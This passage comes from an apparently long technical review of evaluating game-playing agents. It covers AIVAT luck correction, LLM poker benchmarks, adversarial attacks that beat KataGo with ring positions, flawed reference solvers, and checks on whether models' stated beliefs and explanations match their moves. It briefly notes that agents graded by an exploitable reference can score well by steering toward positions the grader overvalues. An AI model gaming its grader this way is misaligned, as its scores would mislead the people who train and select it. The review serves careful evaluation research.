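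In words, the AIVAT result is this averaged payoff, plus the estimated value before each known random choice, minus the estimated value after it. In symbols,

$$\text{AIVAT} = \bar u + \sum_k \Bigl(\sum_a \bar p_k(a)\,\bar V_k(a) - \bar V_k(\hat a_k)\Bigr).$$

Here $k$ indexes the deals and the decisions of players with known policies, and $\hat a_k$ is what happened at point $k$. Bars mark averages over the hidden cards. The payoff is $\bar u$, the probability of choice $a$ is $\bar p_k(a)$, and the estimated value after that choice is $\bar V_k(a)$.

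Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em in which a program played itself. The raw results had a standard deviation of 26.0 chips (the big blind was two chips). MIVAT lowered it to 21.3, adding the average over hidden cards lowered it to 16.1, and AIVAT lowered it to 8.1. With AIVAT, an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands as with raw results to reach the same precision. The program that supplied $V$ played a drastically simplified game and did not distinguish between most hands, so even a crude estimate can greatly reduce the number of hands needed.

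Better estimates reduce the variance more. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective when used to evaluate DeepStack, a strong poker program. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) examined 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54.

### What a poor value estimate costs

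AIVAT and per-decision grading can use the same table of values, but errors in the table affect them differently. Against an equilibrium opponent in Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the queen and folding it both lose one chip on average. Suppose the table wrongly lists calling as losing only half a chip. A grader using that table would count every fold as a half-chip mistake, and grading more hands would only make this false result look more certain.

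With the same table, AIVAT would add 1/6 of a chip after each fold and subtract 1/3 of a chip after each call. An equilibrium player folds twice as often as they call, so the corrections cancel on average. The error leaves some extra noise but doesn't shift the average.

Burch and colleagues saw this in Leduc hold'em, where their values assumed equilibrium play but one opponent called and raised at random. Correcting for the cards and the equilibrium player's choices reduced the standard deviation from 5.76 chips to 1.44. Also correcting for the random opponent's choices increased it to 1.78. Both estimates of the average stayed within two standard errors of the true value, 0.694 chips per hand.

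AIVAT gives only a more precise estimate of an agent's average result. It can show that an agent loses 20 big blinds per hundred hands, but not which decisions caused the loss.

### Choosing the values after seeing the hands

The guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses the value estimate without looking at the hands it will correct. In the card game above, suppose four games include three good cards and one bad one, and the raw results average 6. If the evaluator values a good card at $w$ and a bad card at $-w$, the corrected average is $6 - w/2$. An evaluator who sees the results first can pick $w = 20$ to report −4, or $w = -20$ to report 16.

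Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT*, did this on purpose with real data from 10,000 hands of six-player hold'em that the program Pluribus played against professionals. Their value estimate had a separate adjustable number for every situation that arose, and they tuned those numbers by computer on the same hands.

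When the program tuned the numbers to make the variance as small as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands. This is impossible, because poker players win only what others lose. Kim and Sandholm then tuned the numbers for each player separately, once to make winning look as certain as possible and once to make losing look as certain as possible. Every player appeared to have both won and lost, and all 28 results had p-values below $10^{-63}$.

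Kim and Sandholm don't dispute the original finding that Pluribus was better than its opponents. In chips, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After AIVAT corrected for luck, the result was a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. AIVAT used Pluribus's action probabilities, which its developers knew but Kim and Sandholm didn't. Using White and Bowling's method to correct only for the cards barely reduced the standard error, from 8.8 to 8.5.

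The paper also proposes giving less weight to hands whose estimated values are uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with the raw results, at the risk of some bias. The reduction was 43% compared with the same correction without weights, which was noisier than the raw results.

The evaluator can keep learning during the match. Li and colleagues prove in their AV-AIVAT paper that the average stays correct if the value estimate for each hand uses only earlier hands.

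### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

The GTO Wizard Benchmark applies AIVAT to language models. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received a text description of the game and had no calculators or other tools. All figures below are in big blinds per hundred hands:

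| Agent | Chips won | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
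| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Random actions | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-5.4 won chips at almost six times the rate of a strong professional, but its luck-adjusted result is a heavy loss. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI might have held lowers GPT-5.4's winnings from 29.05 to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4 gives −17.84. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing GPT-5.4's policy because it knows GTO Wizard AI's.

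If AIVAT's median 54-fold reduction in the number of hands needed applies here, GPT-5.4's raw winnings had a standard error of about 27, so a result of +29 was weak evidence. Matching AIVAT's precision from chips alone would have taken about 270,000 hands and cost roughly $100,000, given that the 5,000 hands played cost $1,915.

Even with AIVAT, 5,000 hands are too few to rank the best models. The top five, which include GPT-5.3 on a lower reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.5, are within 6.2 big blinds of each other, and the difference between first and fifth has a standard error of about 6. This is somewhat hard to see in the paper's main results table, which gives one standard error for some models and about two for others.

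These scores leave out frequency mistakes, and Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable. For example, when GPT-5.3 faces a raise before the flop, it re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with most of the others, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The scores also don't show why the models lose. Provost and colleagues read GPT-5.3's explanations and found that it misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating a queen and a nine of different suits as if they were the same suit.

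Later models did better, especially with help. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested a system in which ordinary code classifies the situation, retrieves advice written by poker experts and narrows the model's options. They report thousandths of a big blind per hand, which convert to big blinds per hundred hands when divided by ten:

| Agent | Default prompt (standard error) | With PokerSkill (standard error) |
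| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 (2.5) | −5.7 (2.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 (4.4) | −8.0 (2.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 (2.8) | −8.7 (6.4) |
| Expert rules without a model | — | −13.2 (1.9) |

The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over twice their standard errors, but the one for Opus 4.7 could easily be noise. GPT-5.5 alone did no better than the expert rules alone, but combining them did better than either. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, an undated web page, no major language model has beaten GTO Wizard AI.

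Because hands are expensive, an evaluator may want to stop a match as soon as the result is clear. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every hand and stopping at the first favourable one makes false positives much more likely. In a simulation for the AV-AIVAT paper, this method wrongly found an advantage in 61% of cases where the agent had none. Li, Chen and Huang instead use intervals designed for continuous checking. With AIVAT, these intervals reached a precision of half a big blind per hand after a median of 57 hands. With the raw results, they never reached it in 4,000 to 5,000 hands.

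Half a big blind per hand is imprecise, because it amounts to 50 big blinds per hundred hands. That would separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.3, but it wouldn't separate any of the first five agents in the benchmark's table from each other. In the paper's own resampling test, these intervals also missed the true value in about 12% of AIVAT runs instead of the intended 5%. A stricter kind of interval almost never missed it, but with that kind AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by only about a quarter.

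### What the correction needs

The correction requires known chance probabilities, which most agent tasks lack. Suppose the good card in the first example comes 60% of the time, but the evaluator assumes it comes 50% of the time. The player's true average is 3 chips per game, while the corrected results average 1.4. Unlike a poor value estimate, a wrong probability produces an error that more games won't remove.

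The formula requires the possible outcomes of each chance event and their odds. These are known for cards, but nobody knows the odds that a website will change its layout during a task, that a server will time out or that a search will return a misleading page. Often the evaluator can't even list what else could have happened. The evaluator also needs a number for how promising each intermediate situation is, but this is a smaller obstacle because a rough estimate, perhaps from rollouts, would only make the result less precise.

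The agent's own randomness is easier to handle. A language model picks each word at random, using probabilities that whoever runs the model can read. There are too many possible responses to average over them all, but the evaluator can have the model write several new responses from the same point and use the average of their estimated values instead. This keeps the overall average correct as long as the evaluator fixes the value estimate beforehand and draws the new responses independently.

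Evaluators can also remove some luck without knowing any probabilities. In duplicate bridge, as Zinkevich and colleagues describe, several pairs of players play the same deals, so nobody benefits from better cards. Benchmarks similarly give every agent the same tasks. But the deal is the main source of chance in bridge, whereas chance also affects agents during the task. That is why Bjarnason and colleagues got different scores when they ran the same agent on the same tasks.

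## What happens when the solver is wrong or solves a different game?

Unlike AIVAT, per-decision grading can't tolerate poor value estimates: if the reference misjudges a position, it also misgrades the agent's move there.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Many players, including professionals, use it to analyse their games.

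Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, and training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

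The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

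Suppose an evaluator used KataGo to grade the losing side of such a game. While KataGo still gives that side a high chance of winning, it rates the moves that doom the ring about as highly as any others, so their regret is near zero. Once its estimate collapses, it rates every move as losing, so the regret is near zero again. The player's estimated chance of winning falls from 99% to almost zero without a recorded mistake. In a game without chance, correct values can't fall this way, because an opponent's move can't take away a win the player already had.

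In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the weakness. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty spaces that the opponent can't fill. One rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones is to check the four corner points around each eye, but it fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so its network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges looped ones.

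### What the repairs achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each. KataGo used 65,536 visits per move in all these tests, as did the transformer program:

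| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer network in place of a convolutional one | 78% |

The third repair used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer program played at about the level of top humans but could still be beaten with the ring.

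Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo needed to capture one stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, blocked the recapture. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of this research, called the weakness a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule.

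Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two kinds of network and cut what they call the attack probability from 70.4% to 23.9%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they used 24 games recorded by the earlier researchers, and KataGo's own repairs worked against old attacks but failed against new ones.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misevaluate, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". KataGo now has transformer networks too, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreads in complicated fights. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, the new design alone is no reason to expect immunity.

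KataGo is still an excellent grader for reviewing ordinary games, because rings seldom come up. The risk is greater when developers use its grades to train or select agents, because an agent can score well by steering towards positions that KataGo overvalues.

### The poker reference that lost

Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. From 2021, researchers could test their programs against it online, and it became the strongest publicly accessible benchmark for two-player no-limit hold'em. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GTO Wizard AI, report that their program played 150,000 hands against Slumbot in 2022 and won by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (with a margin of error of 4.1).

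Slumbot computed its policy in advance for a simplified game with a limited set of actions, which makes it vulnerable to opponents who act outside that set. When two players alternate seats, the value of the game is zero, so the 19.4 is also an estimated lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability. Slumbot, the former standard, did about as badly against GTO Wizard AI as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in 2026, though GTO Wizard AI may have improved in between.

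Beating Slumbot doesn't show that GTO Wizard AI is close to equilibrium. KataGo had also beaten its main open-source rivals before anyone trained an attacker against it.

### Rules of thumb presented as optimal play

Solving six-player hold'em is impractical, so some evaluators write down a simple rule and grade against that. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas hold'em and compared each decision with a rule based on pot odds. A player's equity is the share of the pot that their hand would win on average if the betting stopped. The pot odds are the equity needed for a call to break even:

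$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}.$$

Under the rule, a player folds when equity is below the pot odds, calls when the two are within five percentage points, and raises when equity exceeds the pot odds by more than that. The rule doesn't account for later betting, bluffing, or whether weaker hands would call a raise. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, so a player following the rule raises with any equity above 5%, which covers nearly every hand.

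Kuhn poker, the three-card game, shows how far this rule can be from equilibrium. A queen beats one of the two cards the opponent might hold, so its equity is 50% and the rule has the first player bet it. Against an equilibrium opponent, that bet has a regret of 1/6 of a chip. The rule also never bluffs with a jack. A first player who follows the rule loses 1/9 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent, twice the unavoidable loss, and 1/6 to an opponent who knows the rule. An equilibrium player who opens every hand with a check would make the same choice as the rule only when holding the jack.

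Wang calls the rule a simplified heuristic and a fixed reference point, not an exact optimum. But the paper reports agreement with it as "GTO (game theory optimal) adherence", and a reader who sees only Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 62.1% could easily take it as a measure of how well the model plays. In one decision, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% when it needed 16.7% to call, and it called, explaining that its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents. Under the rule, this was an error, but it may well have been good poker, since pot odds indicate whether a call is profitable and not whether a raise is better. Wang's main findings avoid the problem because they compare the model's decisions with the rule the model itself stated.

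*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) makes a stronger claim for its reference, a "game-theory" program it calls a "principled strategic ceiling." In Ludo, players roll a die to race four pieces each around a board, and landing on an opponent's piece usually sends it back to its base. Six language models chose moves in 480 hand-built positions and agreed with the program 40 to 46% of the time. Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of each model's decisions were suboptimal.

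The paper's appendix is more modest. The program searches only two moves ahead and is "not globally optimal". At the end of each line, it scores the position with weights that Jain and Kumar chose by hand:

$$0.0025\,\Delta_{\text{progress}} + 0.20\,\Delta_{\text{finished}} - 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{base}} + 0.01\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ is the player's total minus the opponent's, for squares travelled, pieces finished, pieces still in the base and pieces on safe squares.

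These weights largely determine which models look right. Bringing a piece home adds 0.20, while capturing a piece takes at most about 0.18 from the opponent (0.13 for lost progress and 0.05 for the return to base). So the program brought a piece home rather than capturing in every position that tested this choice, and the paper counts two models that always captured as wrong. If bringing a piece home had a weight of 0.10, capturing an advanced piece would have scored higher. After rolling a six, bringing out a new piece adds about 0.06, while moving another piece six squares adds at most about 0.025, so the program always brought out the new piece when the positions tested that choice.

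Jain and Kumar argue that finishing is better than capturing because it is permanent, while a capture only delays the opponent. They may be right, but the program's preference for the same move is not independent evidence. The program won 59% of 200 games (95% interval roughly 52 to 66%) against a greedy rule that always captures when it could finish instead. The greedy rule still won 41%. The program is probably the better player, but nobody has shown how far either is from the best possible play.

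### Solvers that can see the hidden cards

A solver can also correctly solve a game that the agent wasn't playing. In bridge, four players form two partnerships and hold 13 cards each. One player, the declarer, plays their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up, and tries to win a set number of tricks. The declarer can't see how the other 26 cards are split between the two opponents. Double-dummy analysis, however, calculates how many tricks each side can win if everyone sees all four hands.

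A double-dummy bridge solver works from all four hands, which makes the problem much easier to solve but changes the game. Suppose the declarer is missing a queen and can win an extra trick by guessing which opponent has it. The solver always counts that trick because its input includes the queen's location, while the declarer may have no better than an even chance of guessing correctly.

A natural remedy is to deal the unseen cards at random many times, solve each deal double-dummy and average the results. This doesn't help with the queen, because the solver finds it in every deal. Ian Frank and David Basin analysed this fault in a 1998 study of bridge play and called it strategy fusion. The solver uses a different strategy for each deal, while a player who can't tell the deals apart must use the same one for all of them. If $w$ is the hidden arrangement and $u(\pi,w)$ the payoff from policy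 $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[\max_{\pi} u(\pi,w)\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[u(\pi,w)\bigr].$$

The left side is what the solver calculates, and the right side is the most the player can earn.

Suppose a player can take a guaranteed 0.6 or open one of two doors. One door pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. The player can also pay 0.1 to learn which door it is before choosing.

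| Option | Value with the door known | Value to the player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the safe payment | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guess a door | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pay 0.1 to find out, then choose | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If only the first two options are available, the safe payment is the right choice. But a solver that is given the correct door assigns the safe payment a regret of 0.4 and the gamble a regret of 0. The same reversal occurs whenever the safe payment is between 0.5 and 1. If the player can also pay for information, doing so is the best choice by a wide margin, but the solver assigns it a regret of 0.1. Grading with such a solver therefore penalises both caution and gathering information.

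Under this solver, a player who gambles has no regret for deciding to gamble but half the time has a regret of 1 for picking the wrong door, for an average of 0.5. A player who takes the safe payment has an average regret of 0.4. These averages still rank the two players correctly, because each is the gap between the player's average result and 1. But on individual decisions, the solver penalizes one player for a sound choice and the other for an unlucky guess, which is a form of outcome grading.

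The difference between the two games can be large. In the simulated coding job from *Bellman Language Models*, even a perfect agent would appear to lose about 11 minutes per task to mistakes if it were graded against the controller that sees the hidden variables.

Frank and Basin described another fault, non-locality, which arises because the value of a position can depend on what players would have done elsewhere in the game. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet is in a position worth −1 chip against an equilibrium opponent. A solver given the bettor's card would call against a jack and fold against a king. If it treats the two cards as equally likely, it values the position at +0.5 chips. In equilibrium, only one such bet in four comes from a jack, but even with those odds the solver's value is −0.25, still far too high. The odds can't be worked out from the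 position alone because they depend on how often the bettor bets each card. Equilibrium solvers for poker avoid both faults by computing both players' policies together, with each policy treating all the hands that player can't tell apart in the same way.

Evaluators can test for strategy fusion by grouping decisions in which the agent had the same information. If the reference recommends different actions within a group, and isn't choosing at random, it is using information the agent didn't have.

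### Testing the reference

The easiest test for an engine is to repeat the grading with a deeper search and set aside any grades that change. KataGo's superko blind spot is only a few moves deep, so more search tends to expose it. Errors involving rings are harder to expose this way, as the losses at ten million visits show. Some ratings also change when no attacker is involved. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a collection of computer-analysed openings for a small Go board, with about 70% more data than the previous version. Most lines rated as draws stayed draws, but the ratings of some other variations changed a lot. For a hand-built reference such as the Ludo program, the evaluator can vary the weights as well as the depth, and drop positions where the recommended move changes.

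A second engine helps most when its developers built it differently from the first. The attacker trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but the attacker is so weak that it should never beat a superhuman program. People have since used the ring method to beat several other leading programs. All of them probably learned by playing themselves, so their agreement about a ring position would be poor evidence that they were right.

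Exact solutions let an evaluator measure how often a solver is wrong. In chess, the evaluator can switch off the engine's access to tablebases, run it on positions with seven or fewer pieces, and count how often its chosen move gives away a win or a draw. If it makes no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen positions, its true error rate on such positions is probably below 0.3%. Small error rates matter most when the agent is strong. Suppose the engine mislabels 1% of sound moves and 1% of blunders. If an agent blunders on 20% of its moves, about 4% of the blunders the engine reports are false. If the agent blunders on only 2% of its moves, about a third of the reported blunders are false.

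An engine that plays solved endgames correctly may still fail in positions with more pieces. The gap between solved positions and the full game is wider in Go, because researchers have proved optimal play only on boards of about 5×5. Tseng and colleagues saw their transformer program misjudge rings of stones on boards as small as 11×11, but a 5×5 board has little room for a ring, so testing on solved boards might not reveal the error.

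The most demanding test is to train an attacker against the reference, as the Go researchers did. For a small game and a fixed rule, the evaluator can compute the best response exactly, as with the pot-odds rule in Kuhn poker. Training the ring attacker against KataGo took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, though a later attack on a repaired version needed only about 500 days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits. A successful attack also shows which positions the reference misjudges. A failed attack proves much less. After nine rounds of repair, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the next one still won 42% of its games.

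## Does choosing the solver's move show that an agent reasoned well?

Even a perfect reference grades only what the agent did. An agent that picks the solver's move has zero regret even if it remembered the position, makes the same move in every position, misjudged the situation, or gave a sound explanation that had no influence on its choice.

Kingston and colleagues looked for such cases in their five small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice with one die each, Goofspiel (a bidding game) with four cards, and Dark Hex (a version of Hex with hidden stones) on a 2×2 board. They tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). These models are small, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

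Each model faced four opponents. One always bet, one had learned by playing against itself, and one followed the solver's near-equilibrium policy. The fourth played the best response to a model following that policy, except in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, where it used a fixed policy. The models made nearly 1.2 million decisions in the main runs.

### The same action whatever the cards

To test whether a model's choices depended on the situation, Kingston's group sorted its decisions by who moved first and which actions were legal. A model that took the same action for every prompt in a group had ignored the cards and the earlier play. In 14 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model saw too few different situations to tell. In 16 of the other 46, the model's action never varied within any group.

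Repeating an action isn't always a fault. In 8 of the 46 combinations, the solver's most likely action never varied either. Of the other 38 combinations, the model's action never varied in 10, varied in every group in 8, and varied in only some groups in 20.

In Kuhn poker, OLMo ignored its card completely, yet 83% of its choices were within 0.01 chips of the best action. Qwen and Mistral mostly did respond to their cards, but scored 78% and 80%. In Leduc hold'em, Mistral never varied its action and Qwen usually did, but both scored 88%.

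In Kuhn poker, the only opening that reduces a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent is a bet with the queen. An agent that always checks therefore gets a perfect grade for its openings, and one that opens at random chooses a zero-regret opening five times in six. An evaluator can conclude little from a high score without knowing what a constant or random player would get.

Qwen had an even better score in Dark Hex, where a player can use a move to find out where the opponent's stones are. It captured all the available value of information, but only because the one action it kept repeating happened to reveal something. When the researchers added a record of recent games to the prompt, Qwen's play began to vary and its score fell to 0.39, about the same as choosing at random.

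The models had been running at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply. At a temperature of 0.2, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. A single random deviation is enough to end a constant run, so this drop doesn't show that the models had started using their cards. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. With an earlier version, Mistral didn't use its card in Kuhn poker, but OLMo mostly did.

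When the options were listed in reverse order, Mistral still chose the same action in all 177 Leduc situations compared, so it was repeating a particular action rather than a position in the list. In Liar's Dice, OLMo and Mistral usually switched to a bid that was neither their earlier choice nor the bid now in that choice's old position.

### A wrong belief and the right action

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. Calling is better than folding if the chance that the opponent has the jack is above 25%. If the opponent bets jacks as often as kings, that chance is 50%, so the player should call. A player who wrongly thinks the chance is 90% will also call, with zero regret. Against an opponent who never bluffs, a player with the same belief would lose an extra chip on every call.

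Kingston and colleagues therefore asked the models for their beliefs. After each action, a separate request described the same situation, without the chosen action, and asked for the probability of each possible hidden state. They compared the answer with the posterior, the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays the solver's policy. For a hidden state $w$ and the opponent's actions so far, $h$,

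$$\mu(w\mid h)=\frac{p(w)\,P(h\mid w)}{\sum_{w'}p(w')\,P(h\mid w')}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the opponent acts, and $P(h\mid w)$ is the probability that the solver's policy takes the actions $h$ with $w$. If a player holds the queen in Kuhn poker and an equilibrium opponent bets, the chance that the opponent holds the jack falls from one half to one quarter.

The error in a stated belief $b$ is the share of probability that would have to move to match the posterior:

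$$d(b,\mu)=\tfrac12\sum_w |b(w)-\mu(w)|.$$

A stated belief of 90% when the right answer is 50% is an error of 0.4. The researchers also tested belief-action consistency by calculating the best response to the model's stated belief, accurate or not, and checking whether the model's action matched it. A model can fail either test and pass the other.

| Model | Error in stated belief | Consistency with own belief | Consistency by chance | Margin over chance where actions varied |
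| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.250 | 52.8% | 37.6% | +19 points |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 43.1% | 37.5% | +17 points |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 39.0% | 36.1% | −4 points |

The last column covers only combinations in which the model ignored the situation in fewer than half of its decisions. There were twelve such combinations for Qwen and four for each of the others. The last column also counts the actions taken, while the consistency column uses the probabilities the model gave to its actions.

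The chance level is the share of legal actions that are best responses, so it depends on the game. A random action is consistent with the stated belief 50% of the time in Kuhn poker and Dark Hex, 47% in Leduc, 41% in Goofspiel and 12% in Liar's Dice. OLMo's 52% in Kuhn poker is close to chance, while Qwen's 44% in Liar's Dice is more than three times the chance level for that game.

The models' beliefs were poor. Giving every hidden state the same probability would have produced an error of about 0.35. Stating the odds as they stood at the model's first decision and never updating them would have produced an error of 0.17 to 0.18, lower than that of any of the three models. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the starting odds are correct by definition at the first decision. At later decisions, the models' errors averaged 0.42 to 0.43, about the same as never updating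 would have produced.

There is little sign that Qwen had more accurate beliefs than it stated. If it had, its actions should have fitted the posterior better than its stated beliefs. They beat chance by 19 points when compared with the posterior and by 18 when compared with its stated beliefs.

A more serious objection is that when Kingston and colleagues asked for a belief, they told the model to assume an opponent who couldn't be exploited, but when they asked for an action, they said nothing about the opponent. A model might have imagined a different opponent each time and reasoned consistently about both. Kingston and colleagues accept this and claim only that the two outputs were inconsistent. They also withheld 57 of their 180 belief scores, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, because the model had seen too few different situations or had kept both its belief and its action constant.

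Using one equilibrium as the reference for every opponent can also make a correct belief count as an error. When the opponent always bets, a bet gives no information about their card, so a player with the queen should still think a jack and a king equally likely. The reference puts the chance of a jack at one quarter, so a model that correctly answered one half would get an error of 0.25, the same as Qwen's average. Distance from the reference also doesn't account for other equilibria or the gains from exploiting a weak opponent, so the researchers treat it as a deviation and not as lost value.

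### Explanations that contradict the move

Many models explain their moves, but the explanation can't always be a record of how the model decided. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a model's explanation contradicts its move, which it calls a "knowing-doing gap". In one case, Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten, wrote that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised.

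GPT-4.1-mini judged how well explanations and actions matched, on a scale from 0 to 2, using 20 explanations from each of five models from 2024 and 2025. The averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini. An average of 1.53 would mean that about a quarter of the explanations were flawed if every flawed one scored 0, or about half if every flawed one scored 1. There is little evidence that the judge is reliable. The main check used 20 professional-style explanations prepared with GPT-5, all of which received full marks, so it couldn't show whether the judge detects contradictions.

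A model can learn to sound like an expert without playing any better. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning, then had it practise against itself with rewards for winning. In Leduc hold'em, its score for reasoning from game theory instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.89, above o4-mini's 1.80. But the trained model won fewer chips or lost more than the original did against each of the seven opponents they both faced. They played only 100 games per opponent, so some of the decline may be luck.

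The final system, ToolPoker, calls a poker solver and bases its explanation on the solver's output. It lost only 3 chips in 100 games of Leduc against a near-equilibrium program, and its explanations in limit hold'em scored 1.94 for consistency. Calling a solver is a sensible way to build a poker player, but these results also show that an agent can match the solver and give a consistent explanation when the solver has chosen the move.

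### Checking the steps by rule

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for a judge by asking questions that a simple program can answer. It split each decision in eight games into two or three of these questions. A model choosing a move in Connect Four, for example, first had to report whether either player had a winning move. In Pong, it had to predict where the ball would reach its paddle. Of the 17 models tested, all now old, GPT-4o had the highest average score on these questions, 0.52 out of 1.

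Models with better step scores generally won more, but there were exceptions in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong, 0.97, but its average result was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 (all losses) to 1 (all wins). GPT-4o had a lower step score, 0.92, but a better average result, 0.45. Claude predicted the ball's path correctly but kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball, although the prompt recommended hitting with the corner. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth and missed.

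In Othello, none of the 17 models scored above 0.05 on questions about finding a "wedge", a move between two of the opponent's secure pieces on the edge. GPT-4o still had the best results in that game. The designers considered these questions important, but a model could evidently beat the others without answering them correctly.

A low step score can also result from formatting errors. DeepSeek-R1, tested later, beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by 7 games to 3 in Connect Four but scored 0.18 on the steps, compared with Gemini's 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to state its intermediate answers in the required form.

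Lin and colleagues had models play against themselves with different prompts, which gives some evidence of whether the written steps influenced the moves. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-4o with the step-by-step questions won 14 games, drew 1 and lost 5 against GPT-4o with a general instruction to think step by step. In Connect Four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 10 and lost 10 in the same comparison. The questions seem to have helped GPT-4o, but those prompts also contained strategy advice, which may have made the difference.

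### Remembered positions

Memory is harder to detect because developers rarely publish their training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated instead how familiar a position was likely to be. They made three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
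- Nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start, and none was in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

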